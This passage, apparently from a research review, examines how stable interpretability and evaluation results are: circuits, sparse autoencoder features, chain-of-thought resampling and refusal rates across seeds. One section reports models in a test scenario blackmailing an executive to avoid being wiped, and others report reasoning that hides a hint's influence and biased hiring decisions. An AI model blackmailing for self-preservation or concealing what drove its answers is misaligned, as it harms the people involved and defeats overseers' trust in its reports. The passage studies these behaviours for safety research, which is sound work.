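The circuits differ within a small part of the model, though. When Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once for GPT-2 small on the year task, the 330 circuits used only 464 of the 32,491 connections, and 94 connections appeared in at least 30% of the circuits. They acknowledge that the circuits may share a stable core of connections while the others change, which the Jaccard index can hide because it counts every connection equally.

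Some settings also change what is being measured. Researchers can corrupt an input by adding random noise instead of swapping a name, and the circuit then depends on how strong the noise is. The connections that carry the effect of weak noise may differ from those that carry the effect of strong noise.

### A better score removes part of the variation

Wu and colleagues propose a method they call CEAP, which corrects the error in the example above. Let *a_k* be a connection's value after step *k* of *K* steps, and *s_k* the slope of the output there. The two scores are

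EAP-IG: (a_K − a_0) × (1/K) Σ_k s_k

CEAP: Σ_k s_k × (a_{k+1} − a_k).

CEAP multiplies each slope by the distance the value moves while that slope applies. In the example this gives 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3, which is the true effect. Wu and colleagues prove that their score, computed exactly, always ranks connections correctly when their effects add up. In a real network the effects interact, so CEAP remains an approximation.

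They tested CEAP on GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models, with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters. For each of the same three tasks, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000, found a circuit for each set and compared all six pairs of circuits. The circuits from CEAP overlapped as much as or more than those from EAP-IG, and matched the full model's behaviour about equally well. Some of the instability under new data therefore came from the scoring method rather than the model.

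### Different wordings use different circuits

Wu and colleagues ran that comparison separately for each template, meaning a sentence pattern with slots for the nouns or names. They had found that the circuit depends largely on the template. When they traced a separate circuit for each of 1,000 verb prompts in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups. Circuits also depended on the template in the other two tasks and in Pythia-160M.

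Wu and colleagues found that the full model favoured the intended verb form by 12 percentage points on the prompt "The teachers the parent". With the circuit traced on that prompt, the lead was 7 points. With a circuit traced on "The senators like to watch television shows and", the model favoured the wrong form by 22 points. A developer who adjusts a circuit to make a model refuse dangerous requests could likewise get the opposite result on an untested wording.

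In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a method that traces one prompt at a time and needs no corrupted input. In the names task, GPT-2's circuits depended strongly on which name came first, while Pythia's depended on smaller differences in wording. Across languages, the models reused components, but the signals between them often differed.

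Méloux and colleagues' circuits have an average overlap of 0.80 after paraphrasing, and averaging over templates is a likely reason. Suppose one template uses connections 1 to 10 and another uses 11 to 20. Any dataset with an even mix of the two gives the same circuit of 20 connections, so the overlap between datasets is perfect, even though the two templates' circuits share no connections and the average circuit describes neither template. If the mix changes from one dataset to the next, the average circuit changes too, which may explain some of the instability under bootstrapping.

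As with repeated answers in Miller's formula for test scores, using more prompts per template or a less noisy scoring method reduces only the variance within templates. The variance between templates is a property of the model. Adding templates makes the average more precise but doesn't reduce the differences between them, so a researcher who wants to know how the model handles a particular wording has to trace that wording.

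Wu and colleagues consider the dependence on templates a shortcoming of current models, since a person can solve every version of the task the same way. They doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, because nobody can try every wording. They also tested whether sparse models, which are trained to have few non-zero parameters, use the same circuit across templates. On two programming tasks, the circuits still differed. Sparser models had more overlap between templates, but also more overlap between unrelated tasks, so they may just have been reusing the same parts for more purposes.

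### Single inputs

A circuit that works well on average can look terrible on one input. Wu and colleagues measure its unfaithfulness as

U = |1 − Q_circuit / Q_model|,

where Q is the change in the output when the input goes from corrupted to clean. Suppose Q is 0.40 for the model and 0.36 for the circuit on one input, and 0.01 and −0.03 on another. The gap is 0.04 both times, but U is 0.1 on the first input and 4 on the second, because the second division is by a number close to zero.

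Real results follow this pattern. U reached about 80 on one verb prompt, and extreme values generally occurred where the model's own Q was tiny. The plain gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on such inputs. Wu and colleagues conclude that this variation is largely benign. They recommend dividing the summed gaps by the model's summed Q, which gives 0.08/0.41, or about 0.2, for the two inputs above, compared with 2.05 for the average of U. However, gaps in opposite directions cancel in the sum.

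### Larger models and coarser circuits

All these models are small. The largest has about one billion parameters in Méloux and colleagues' study and 2.8 billion in Wu and colleagues'. The tasks use short, grammatical prompts and one-word answers. On the names task, Llama's circuits were less stable under bootstrapping than GPT-2 small's, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

Circuits appear more stable in somewhat larger models. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, traced the circuits that five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters use to rate texts. When they paraphrased the instructions, the new circuits overlapped the originals about as much as circuits from two halves of the same data did. Only renaming the labels of the prompt's fields noticeably reduced the overlap. This is a milder test than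 Wu and colleagues', since paraphrasing the instructions leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. In the larger models, the same components kept appearing but the top connections varied between halves of the data, which Feldhus and colleagues attribute to several equivalent pathways.

Whole components recur across prompts more reliably than individual neurons do. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, traced a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task in models with two to four billion parameters. With EAP-IG, components that appeared for at least half of the prompts made up a median of 88.6% of each prompt's circuit. For individual neurons, the figure was 3.9%.

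However, the stable circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. Disabling a task's own components lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling those of other tasks. Circuits for different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, whereas the circuits that EAP-IG and a second scoring method found for the same task had an index of only 0.23. A circuit of whole components can therefore be stable because it contains parts that are needed for almost every task.

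### Sparse autoencoder features across seeds

Researchers also look for units of explanation that are easier to interpret than neurons. One method is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on a language model's internal activations. The autoencoder rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of thousands. One feature might respond to adverbs such as "often" and "sometimes". Some researchers hope to list all of a model's features this way and use the list to check safety properties, such as that the model never lies.

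The autoencoder starts from random weights, so its seed can change the dictionary even though the language model stays the same. To compare two dictionaries, researchers usually count two features as the same if the cosine similarity of their directions is at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two seeds shared only 30% of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B and 42% of about 33,000 for Pythia-160M. Across nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in no other dictionary. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its counterpart under another seed had a similarity of 0.10.

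Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10%, the unstable features, reappeared in at most 5%. After longer training, on ten billion tokens, about 8% were still unstable. In autoencoders of the same size trained on Google's Gemma-2 2B, between 0.5% and 4% of features were unstable, depending on the layer.

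Agreement between seeds depends heavily on the autoencoder's design. The figures above are for the TopK type, which describes each activation with a fixed number of features, *k*. An older type, which penalises large activations, had only 0.3% unstable features on GPT-2 but reproduced the activations less accurately. For the small model Pythia-70m, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 64% of features recurred in all three seeds when *k* was 64, 56% when it was 128 and 3% when it was 256. At 256, nearly four fifths of the features were practically never active. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports better agreement between seeds after changing the training method. Much of the seed dependence therefore comes from the autoencoder. The true agreement may be lower than these shares suggest, because Paulo and Belrose,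 Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all kept the order of the training data the same across seeds.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features mostly respond to surface patterns such as word fragments, and that removing them has little effect on the language model's predictions. The features are not pure noise, though, because together they span nearly the same region of the activation space in every run, even where their individual directions differ.

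For a safety team, recurrence across seeds is a useful check on a feature that seems to detect something such as deception. A convincing description is not enough, because Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights, and many of those features still got high interpretability scores, but hardly any recurred. It is also risky to conclude that a model has no deception feature because one dictionary lacks it, since another seed might have produced one.

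## Stated reasons across samples

Features and circuits describe a single pass through the network, which produces one token. A model that reasons in text before it answers makes thousands of passes, and its chain of thought is just one of many it could have sampled. Sampling again from the start shows other reasons the model could have given, and sampling again from a given sentence measures how much that sentence changed the answer. Explanations that a model writes after answering also vary between samples, although they cannot affect the answer.

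### From a trace to the effect of one sentence

A model that writes "This candidate is overqualified" and then rejects the candidate might have rejected them just as often after writing a different sentence. The sentence may therefore not be the reason for the rejection, even though it looks like it.

An older test, forced answering, stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer at once. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this 100 times per sentence and compared the answers before and after each sentence. On this measure, calculations matter most. However, if the model needs a certain step and always takes it late in the trace, it will fail whenever the test stops it earlier, so an early sentence that leads to the step gets no credit.

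Their alternative lets the model finish. Let a trace consist of sentences S_1 to S_M and an answer A. To test S_i, the researchers keep everything before it, let the model write a new sentence T_i and carry on to a new answer A′, and do this 100 times. Another 100 rollouts keep S_i and continue from there. The resampling importance of S_i is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of answers:

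resampling importance(S_i) = D_KL[ p(A′) ‖ p(A) ].

This measure comes out too low when the new sentence repeats the old one in other words. Bogdan and colleagues therefore count only the rollouts in which the new sentence has a different meaning:

counterfactual importance(S_i) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T_i ≉ S_i) ‖ p(A) ].

The sign ≉ means that the two sentences are less similar than the median pair in the dataset. The researchers measure similarity by turning each sentence into a list of numbers with an embedding model and taking the cosine similarity of the two lists.

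They applied the measure to a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and ten hard mathematics problems, each of which the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect trace. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt had more effect than sentences that recalled facts or calculated. Forced answering and resampling therefore identify different sentences as important in the same traces. A calculation changes the answer the model would give at that moment, but an earlier plan may already have made the calculation inevitable.

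### Ideas that come back

A model can also leave an idea out of one sentence and return to it ten sentences later. Macar and colleagues measure this persistence, which they call resilience, with a loop:

1. Resample from the position of the target sentence.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is most similar to the target.
3. If the similarity is above the median, add one to the count and resample again from that sentence.
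4. Otherwise stop. The count is the resilience score.

They then compute the sentence's effect from only those rollouts in which the idea never returns:

counterfactual++ importance(S_i) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T_j ≉ S_i for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ].

One of the problems in Bogdan and colleagues' study asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model starts from the fact that each base-16 digit takes four binary digits, which suggests 5 × 4 = 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three. Suppose that with the "four digits each" sentence in place, the model answers 19 in 30% of rollouts and 20 in the rest. When it resamples the sentence, half of the rollouts repeat the idea at once, a sixth return to it later and a third never use it. The model answers 19 in 30% of the rollouts that use the idea and in 90% of those that don't. The three measures then give different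 results:

| Measure | Rollouts that count as "without the sentence" | Share answering 19 | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | all | 50% | 0.09 |
| Counterfactual | those with a different next sentence | 70% | 0.34 |
| Counterfactual++ | those in which the idea never returns | 90% | 0.79 |

The last figure is the closest to the effect of the idea itself, but selecting rollouts by what happens later can also select them by outcome. If a model drops an idea because it has already settled on another answer, the measure wrongly attributes the difference in outcomes to the idea.

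All three measures require a lot of computation. The traces in Bogdan and colleagues' study averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so sampling 100 rollouts from every sentence of one trace can take about 30 million tokens. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) criticizes resampling for this computation and for measuring what happens across new continuations rather than how a sentence affected the text the model actually wrote. Bogdan and colleagues also tried a more local method. They blocked the network's attention to one sentence and recorded how the probabilities of later tokens changed. The resulting scores correlated positively with the resampling scores in 19 of 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20.

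### Self-preservation in the blackmail scenario

Macar and colleagues applied their measures to the scenario that produced the sentence about survival taking precedence. The model plays Alex, an AI system that handles email at a consulting firm. From the inbox, it learns that the firm will wipe it at 5 p.m., that only the new technology chief can prevent this, and that he is having an affair. They tested four reasoning models with downloadable weights: two Qwen models, a Nemotron model and DeepSeek-R1. For each model, they collected 20 traces that led to blackmail and sampled 100 rollouts from each sentence in those traces at a temperature of 0.7.

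A judge model sorted the final responses into six classes: explicit blackmail, veiled threats, whistleblowing, deception, professional appeals and acceptance. A language model also labelled every sentence by its function, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage, making a plan or asserting the need to survive.

All kinds of sentence had roughly the same effect when measured by plain counterfactual importance. Differences appeared only when the researchers removed ideas completely. Self-preservation sentences were the easiest to remove in all four models and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points for a model that blackmails half the time. It is unclear whether 100 rollouts are enough to establish so small an effect. Planning sentences, such as a proposal to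 email the technology chief and threaten to expose the affair, were harder to remove and had a larger effect.

Macar and colleagues conclude that the self-preservation sentences work more like rationalizations than causes. Their case is stronger because the labelling model had instructions to count a plan that stressed survival as self-preservation, not planning, which if anything should have raised the self-preservation score. The high score for plans is less informative. A rollout without a plan to blackmail can hardly end in blackmail, so such plans would probably score high whatever led the model to them.

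The result concerns sentences about survival and does not test self-preservation as a motive. The emails announcing the wipe stay in the prompt in every rollout, and they could push a model towards blackmail whether or not the trace mentions survival. Testing the motive would require changing the emails. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and do not claim to have settled whether self-preservation occurs in current models. They have shown that a striking sentence in a trace can have almost no effect on what the model does next, so quoting it is weak evidence of why the model acted.

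### Handwritten and resampled sentences

Writing a sentence into a trace by hand takes much less compute than resampling, and earlier researchers often tested chains of thought this way. Macar and colleagues compared the two approaches in the blackmail scenario and a whistleblowing scenario. They inserted sentences meant to deter the model: expressions of doubt or ethical concern, pauses, questions, alternatives, and statements about the consequences of acting. Some were handwritten, and others came from another model's traces or from other traces by the same model. For the resampled sentences, they had the model write many candidates at the exact point of insertion and kept those with the intended meaning.

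They then classified the text immediately after each insertion. In the remaining cases, which the table omits, this text acknowledged the inserted sentence but kept to the plan.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
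| Same model, other trace | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled in place | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

These differences were modest, especially for changes of plan in the blackmail scenario, but the final outcomes differed much more. Sentences from the other three sources mostly left the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing nearly unchanged, while resampled sentences lowered it considerably, in some cases by 100%. Many of the early changes of plan that followed sentences from the other sources probably did not last.

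The model's next probabilities depend only on the text, not on who wrote it, so the resampled sentences must have worked better than handwritten ones because of what they said and how well they fitted the surrounding text. A doubt about the specific step the model has just proposed is more likely to change what follows than a generic "Actually, I'm not sure about this." If a researcher inserts a handwritten objection and nothing changes, that doesn't show that the chain of thought plays no part in the decision. Self-preservation sentences had almost no effect, whether they were resampled or not.

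### Hints that work without a mention

A trace can also leave out a real cause of the answer. Macar and colleagues had a DeepSeek model answer each of a set of multiple-choice questions 100 times with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and 100 times without it. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least 10 percentage points. For each, they picked one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

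They then put the first *i* sentences of a trace after the same question with the hint removed, sampled 100 completions from the model, and recorded how often it still gave the hinted answer. Repeating this for every *i* shows where in the trace the hint's influence lies.

The share of hinted answers generally rose gradually along the trace, with no single sentence responsible for the rise. Once the hint was removed, the model did not immediately spot a flaw and change course. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, also appeared 30% less often in traces written under the hint. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning, in which the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider.

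Some of the rise would occur with any trace that ends in the hinted answer, since later sentences lean towards the conclusion. Transplanting traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would show how much of the effect comes from the hint. The 40 questions also include only cases where the hint changed the answer, which hints of this kind usually fail to do. Even so, someone who reads one of these traces looking for a lie may find only reasonable-looking steps.

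The same reasoning can also lead different models to the same answer. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, gave several models the same chain of thought for medical calculations, after removing any explicit statement of the answer. Agreement between the models rose from 25% to 66%, and they also agreed more often on wrong answers. Agreement among models that have read the same rationale is therefore little evidence that the rationale is correct.

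### Hiring decisions across 500 traces

Resampling also helps find a bias that no single trace shows. Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. Each résumé came in four versions that differed only in the name, which suggested a Black or white man or woman. They chose eight résumés on which the model's answers varied (46% yes on average) and sampled 500 traces of each version, 16,000 in all.

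Running 100 rollouts from every sentence of so many traces would have been far too expensive, so they ran only one. A single rollout says almost nothing about a single sentence. But sentences with similar meanings recur across traces, so the researchers replaced names and pronouns with neutral words, sorted each résumé's sentences into 32 clusters and averaged within each cluster C:

Effect(C) = average over s_i in C of [ p(yes | trace up to s_i) − p(yes | trace up to s_{i−1}) ].

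Sentences that called the candidate overqualified were among those that most lowered the chance of an interview. Mentions of unrelated strengths, such as speaking two languages, often lowered it too. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect of its own, because the text before it had already determined the answer. Ranking sentences by how often they appear with rejections would have put it near the top.

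The researchers next compared the traces for Black women and white men, the two groups with the largest difference in decisions. The difference in how often a sentence appeared for each group correlated weakly with the sentence's effect on the decision (*r* = 0.25), accounting for about 6% of the variation between clusters. In a separate regression, the presence or absence of certain sentences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between the groups, and the result was significant for five of the eight résumés. This regression uses correlations without resampling, so it is weaker evidence that the sentences caused the difference.

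Suppose the model rejects a candidate and writes that they are overqualified. That reason may be true of the résumé and may have lowered the chance of an interview, so this trace would pass an honest check. The bias only appears across samples, when the model gives the same reason more often under one name than another.

### The same answer with a different reason

When a model is asked to explain an answer it has already given, its reason may change between samples even if the answer does not. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, reanalysed data in which four models each approved or declined 50 cases three times at temperature zero. All three decisions matched but the text of the reason changed in 38 of 100 combinations of model and case for the two Llama models, and in 22 of 100 for two OpenAI models with downloadable weights. The decision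 varied in only 2 of 100 combinations for each pair of models.

These counts register any change in wording, including harmless rephrasing. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter comparison for chains of thought. It takes only samples that reach the most common answer, splits their reasoning into single claims, and defines the distance between two claims *c* and *c′* as

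d(c, c′) = 1 − ½ [ p(c ⇒ c′) + p(c′ ⇒ c) ],

where a language model supplies the probability that one claim implies the other. Paraphrases get a distance near 0, while "the text has 185 words" and "the text has 192 words" should get a distance near 1. Embeddings are cheaper but can place contradictory claims close together. The same weakness could affect the resampling studies, which rely on embeddings to decide whether an idea has returned.

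How much reasons differ in substance depends on the question. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, had four models judge whether 320 generated career texts followed their instructions. Each judge wrote a short justification before every verdict and repeated each evaluation 90 times at temperature zero. The verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time. Shergadwala grouped equivalent justifications and measured reasoning stability as the share of runs in the largest group:

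| Question to the judge | Reasoning stability |
|---|---|
| Does the text contain a specific required phrase? | 99% |
| Is the feedback clear and direct? | 59% |
| Is the career vision action-oriented? | 35% |
| Does the review stay within 200 words? | 19% |

A judge checking the word limit might count 185 words in one run and 192 in the next and still give the same verdict, but at least one of those counts is wrong. The grouping is strict, since it treats counts of 155 and 156 words as different, but even a small miscount means the stated evidence is wrong. A low score on the career vision is less worrying, because a text can be action-oriented for several reasons at once. A judge can cite "transform" in one run and "lead" in another, and both may be good evidence.

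*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) held the answer fixed and varied only the explanation. Two small Llama models answered multiple-choice questions and then gave five explanations for each answer, sampled at a temperature of 0.7. The researchers used feature attributions to rank the question's words by their influence on the answer and on each explanation, then compared each explanation's ranking with the answer's. On one set of common-sense questions, using LIME attributions, the larger model's rank correlations averaged 0.05 for the worst of the five explanations, 0.18 overall and 0.32 for the best.

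LIME's own sampling noise inflates this gap, because the best and worst of five noisy scores will differ even if the explanations are equally good. A form of Integrated Gradients, which has no such noise, gave 0.34 for the worst explanation and 0.49 for the best. This gap is smaller but still substantial, so some of the variation comes from the explanations themselves. A user who asks once gets one of the five at random and can't tell whether it is the best or the worst.

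### Mentions of a known influence

When researchers plant an influence, they can check whether the model mentions it. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes a test in which a sentence attributes a wrong answer to an outside authority, such as a domain expert. The sentence raised the share of answers that matched the wrong answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked in a separate turn to explain their answers, three of the four models cited the authority in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%. At such low rates, a new sample would nearly always omit the influence again, so the explanations are stable in this respect but wrong about why the model gave its answer.

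Higher rates are harder to interpret. Like the equal scores of Models A and B, a mention rate of 20% can mean one time in five on every question, or every time on a fifth of the questions. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, introduced a measure that distinguishes these cases. They sampled 128 chains of thought per question. If *n* of them reached the hinted answer and *c* of those mentioned the hint, then

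faithful@k = average over questions of [ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* samples from *n*. The measure estimates the chance that at least one of *k* samples mentions the hint. With 16 samples it would be about 97% for the model that mentions the hint one time in five on every question, but still 20% for the model that mentions it only on certain questions.

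When the hint came from a Stanford professor, the measure rose to almost 0.9 at 16 samples for Google's Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 0.5 for two Llama models. When the hint was hidden in the prompt's formatting or in metadata, extra samples made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that much of the apparent unfaithfulness in the professor's case is incompleteness, because the model can mention the hint but a short text has to leave something out.

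Their distinction is useful, but a high faithful@k doesn't mean that someone who reads a model's reasoning once is likely to see the hint mentioned. If the model mentioned the hint 13% of the time on every question, faithful@16 would reach 0.9, but a single reading would miss the hint 87% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava make a stronger point with a separate causal analysis, in which hints acted partly through the chain of thought even when the text never mentioned them. This fits the transplant experiment and means that a missing mention doesn't prove the written reasoning is irrelevant.

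*Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models and found that their chains of thought acknowledged an influential hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. These rates also depend on how acknowledgement is judged. A different judging procedure raised the figure for Qwen3.5-27B from 68.3% to 98.9% and lowered the figure for OLMo-3.1-32B-Think from 81.0% to 71.9%.

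### What a single run can establish

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue in their position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (July 2026) that tests of faithfulness overlook variation in a model's answers and explanations. Many tests assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, and that a model treats similar inputs similarly only if its reasoning is similar. Both assumptions are doubtful for a language model, because the same model can give different answers and explanations for an identical prompt, and deleting a comma can change its output. Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that testers should not treat single runs as definitive evidence of faithfulness and should measure sensitivity to the prompt as a separate source of variation.

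The objection is strongest for judgments about individual explanations. An average over thousands of questions can be precise with one sample per question, but it doesn't show whether the model would give a particular explanation again.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt that language models can explain themselves at all, because a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no separate access to how that process works. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) found more hopeful results for larger models in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They asked ten Llama and Qwen models, ranging from one billion to more than 70 billion parameters, to classify a text and then edit it as little as possible so that their own classification would change. The edit counted as faithful if the model did change its classification. The success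 rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

A model can succeed at this task without self-knowledge. Changing "superb" to "awful" in a film review would change almost any competent classifier's output, and larger models are better at both editing and classifying. Prompting the models to identify the key evidence first made their edits smaller and closer to what human annotators had marked, but also less likely to change the classification, so the explanations were less faithful even though they looked better.

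Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used a test that depends less on editing skill. A second model tries to predict how the first will answer a slightly different question, once with the first model's explanation and once without it. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

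If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, it removes a quarter of the errors, so the gain is 25%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. This is evidence that a model has some special knowledge of its own decisions, but it doesn't show how much or how reliable that knowledge is.

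Mayne and colleagues found that the gain rose steadily with size among Qwen 3 models and tended to rise among Gemma 3 models, but showed no clear trend among proprietary models. The share of explanations that led all five predicting models to the wrong answer fell from 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model to 7.4% for one with 32 billion parameters. For the proprietary models they listed, it was between 5.8% and 8.8%. Larger models therefore seem to give fewer misleading explanations up to a point, but a minority of explanations are still misleading.

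Mayne and colleagues took only one output per input, so some of these cases may be due to chance. In one of them, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not intervening. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved. If a model swerves in 30% of samples regardless of the pedestrians' sex, a pair of answers like this will sometimes occur by chance. Claude Opus 4.5 answered in much the same way, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but only repeated sampling of both versions could rule it out.

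## Evaluation scores across repeated runs and temperatures

Repeating each question reduces prediction noise but not data noise, so how many times a tester should repeat it depends on how much each kind of noise contributes to the score's variance. This distinction also explains why setting the temperature to zero is a poor way to get a steadier score.

### Splitting the variance

The split follows from the law of total variance. Suppose a tester asks a randomly drawn question once and records a score *s*, which is 1 if the answer is right (or harmful, in a safety test) and 0 otherwise. If *x* is the model's chance of scoring 1 on that question, then

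Var(s) = Var(x) + E[ x(1 − x) ],

where E is the average over questions. The first term is the data noise. The second is the prediction noise, which the tester can divide by *K* by asking each question *K* times.

In Miller's example from the first section, where *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of *x* is 1/2 and the average of *x*² is 1/3, so the data noise is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 and the prediction noise is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. With *K* answers per question, the variance per question is

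1/12 + 1/(6K) = 1/4 × (1 + 2/K)/3.

| Answers per question | Reduction in variance | Standard error with 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5.0 points |
| 2 | 33% | 4.1 points |
| 4 | 50% | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 60% | 3.2 points |
| No limit | 67% | 2.9 points |

Most of the gain comes from the first few repeats. New questions help more than repeats, if the tester has them. Asking 400 questions once gives a standard error of 2.5 points, while asking 100 questions four times gives 3.5 points. Repeats make sense when good questions are scarce or expensive, or when the tester wants to know the success rate on each question. *Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2026) uses these rates to score the difficulty of individual prompts and to find errors in benchmarks.

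A tester who measures the split from real data has to allow for the small number of repeats. Model A from the first section complies with every harmful request 10% of the time. With five answers per request, its observed rates will mostly be 0% or 20%, with a standard deviation of 13 points, so the requests will seem to have different compliance rates although they don't. Wang corrects for this by subtracting the variance that prediction noise alone would produce. On a mathematics benchmark with five answers per question, estimates of data noise were off by about 70% without this correction, and adding questions did not reduce the error.

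### Comparing two models

Testers often want to know whether a new version of a model is better or safer than the old one. If both versions answer the same questions, the noise that matters is the noise in the difference between their scores. Questions that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the other, so much of the data noise cancels out. The prediction noise doesn't cancel, because each version's answers are sampled independently, so the two prediction variances add.

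Wang measured both parts for over 100,000 pairs of models, and the revised version of the study confirms that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in such paired comparisons. One example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two typical models that each solve about half of them, the smallest difference that counts as statistically significant depends heavily on the method:

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed |
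|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, one answer per question | 6 points | 11 points |
| Separate scores, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired by question, one answer | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired by question, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

The gain from averaging can be larger for two models that share most of their training. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues to fix, Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model. Prediction noise produced a standard error about six times that from data noise. Averaging 36 answers per question would make the two standard errors equal and cut the total error to about a quarter. Averaging over five successive training checkpoints raised the observed difference from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

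Data noise and prediction noise are closer in size for a single model's score. Wang found that success rates on individual questions roughly follow a Beta distribution with parameters *p* and 1 − *p*, where *p* is the model's average score. Under this distribution, many questions have success rates near 0 or 1, and the data noise and prediction noise both equal *p*(1 − *p*)/2. Repeated sampling can then cut the variance by at most half, compared with two thirds in Miller's example. Wang's data all come from tests with right and wrong answers, so refusals may behave differently.

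Models A and B from the first section both comply with 10% of requests on average, but they also differ when sampled repeatedly. An attacker who can try each request 22 times would get help with about 90% of requests from Model A but only 10% from Model B, which always grants the same ones.

### Refusals that change with the seed

Many safety tests send each harmful request only once. Larsen (2026) tested how much this matters in *The Instability of Safety* by sending 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

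A request counts as flipped if its answers did not all get the same label. In the October 2026 revision of the study, 18 to 28% of requests flipped, depending on the model:

| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
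| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

For the Llama model, Larsen also checked how often a single answer's label matched the majority label of the five answers at that temperature. A larger Llama model was the judge for this check. Agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0, 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1.0. Larsen therefore recommends one sample per request at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

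The share of requests that a model is seen to both refuse and comply with grows with the number of samples, so it is not a fixed property of the model. If a model complies with a request 5% of the time, the chance of seeing both outcomes is 23% with five samples, 64% with 20 and over 99% with 100. The chance that two random responses disagree is a better measure because it doesn't depend on the number of samples. It equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the compliance rate, or 9.5% in this example.

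Agreement with the majority is inflated because the single answer is one of the five. If a model refuses exactly half the time, one answer would match the majority of its group 69% of the time but would not help predict the next answer. The majority is also the wrong target for most safety purposes, because a request that gets dangerous help in two of five attempts would count as a refusal.

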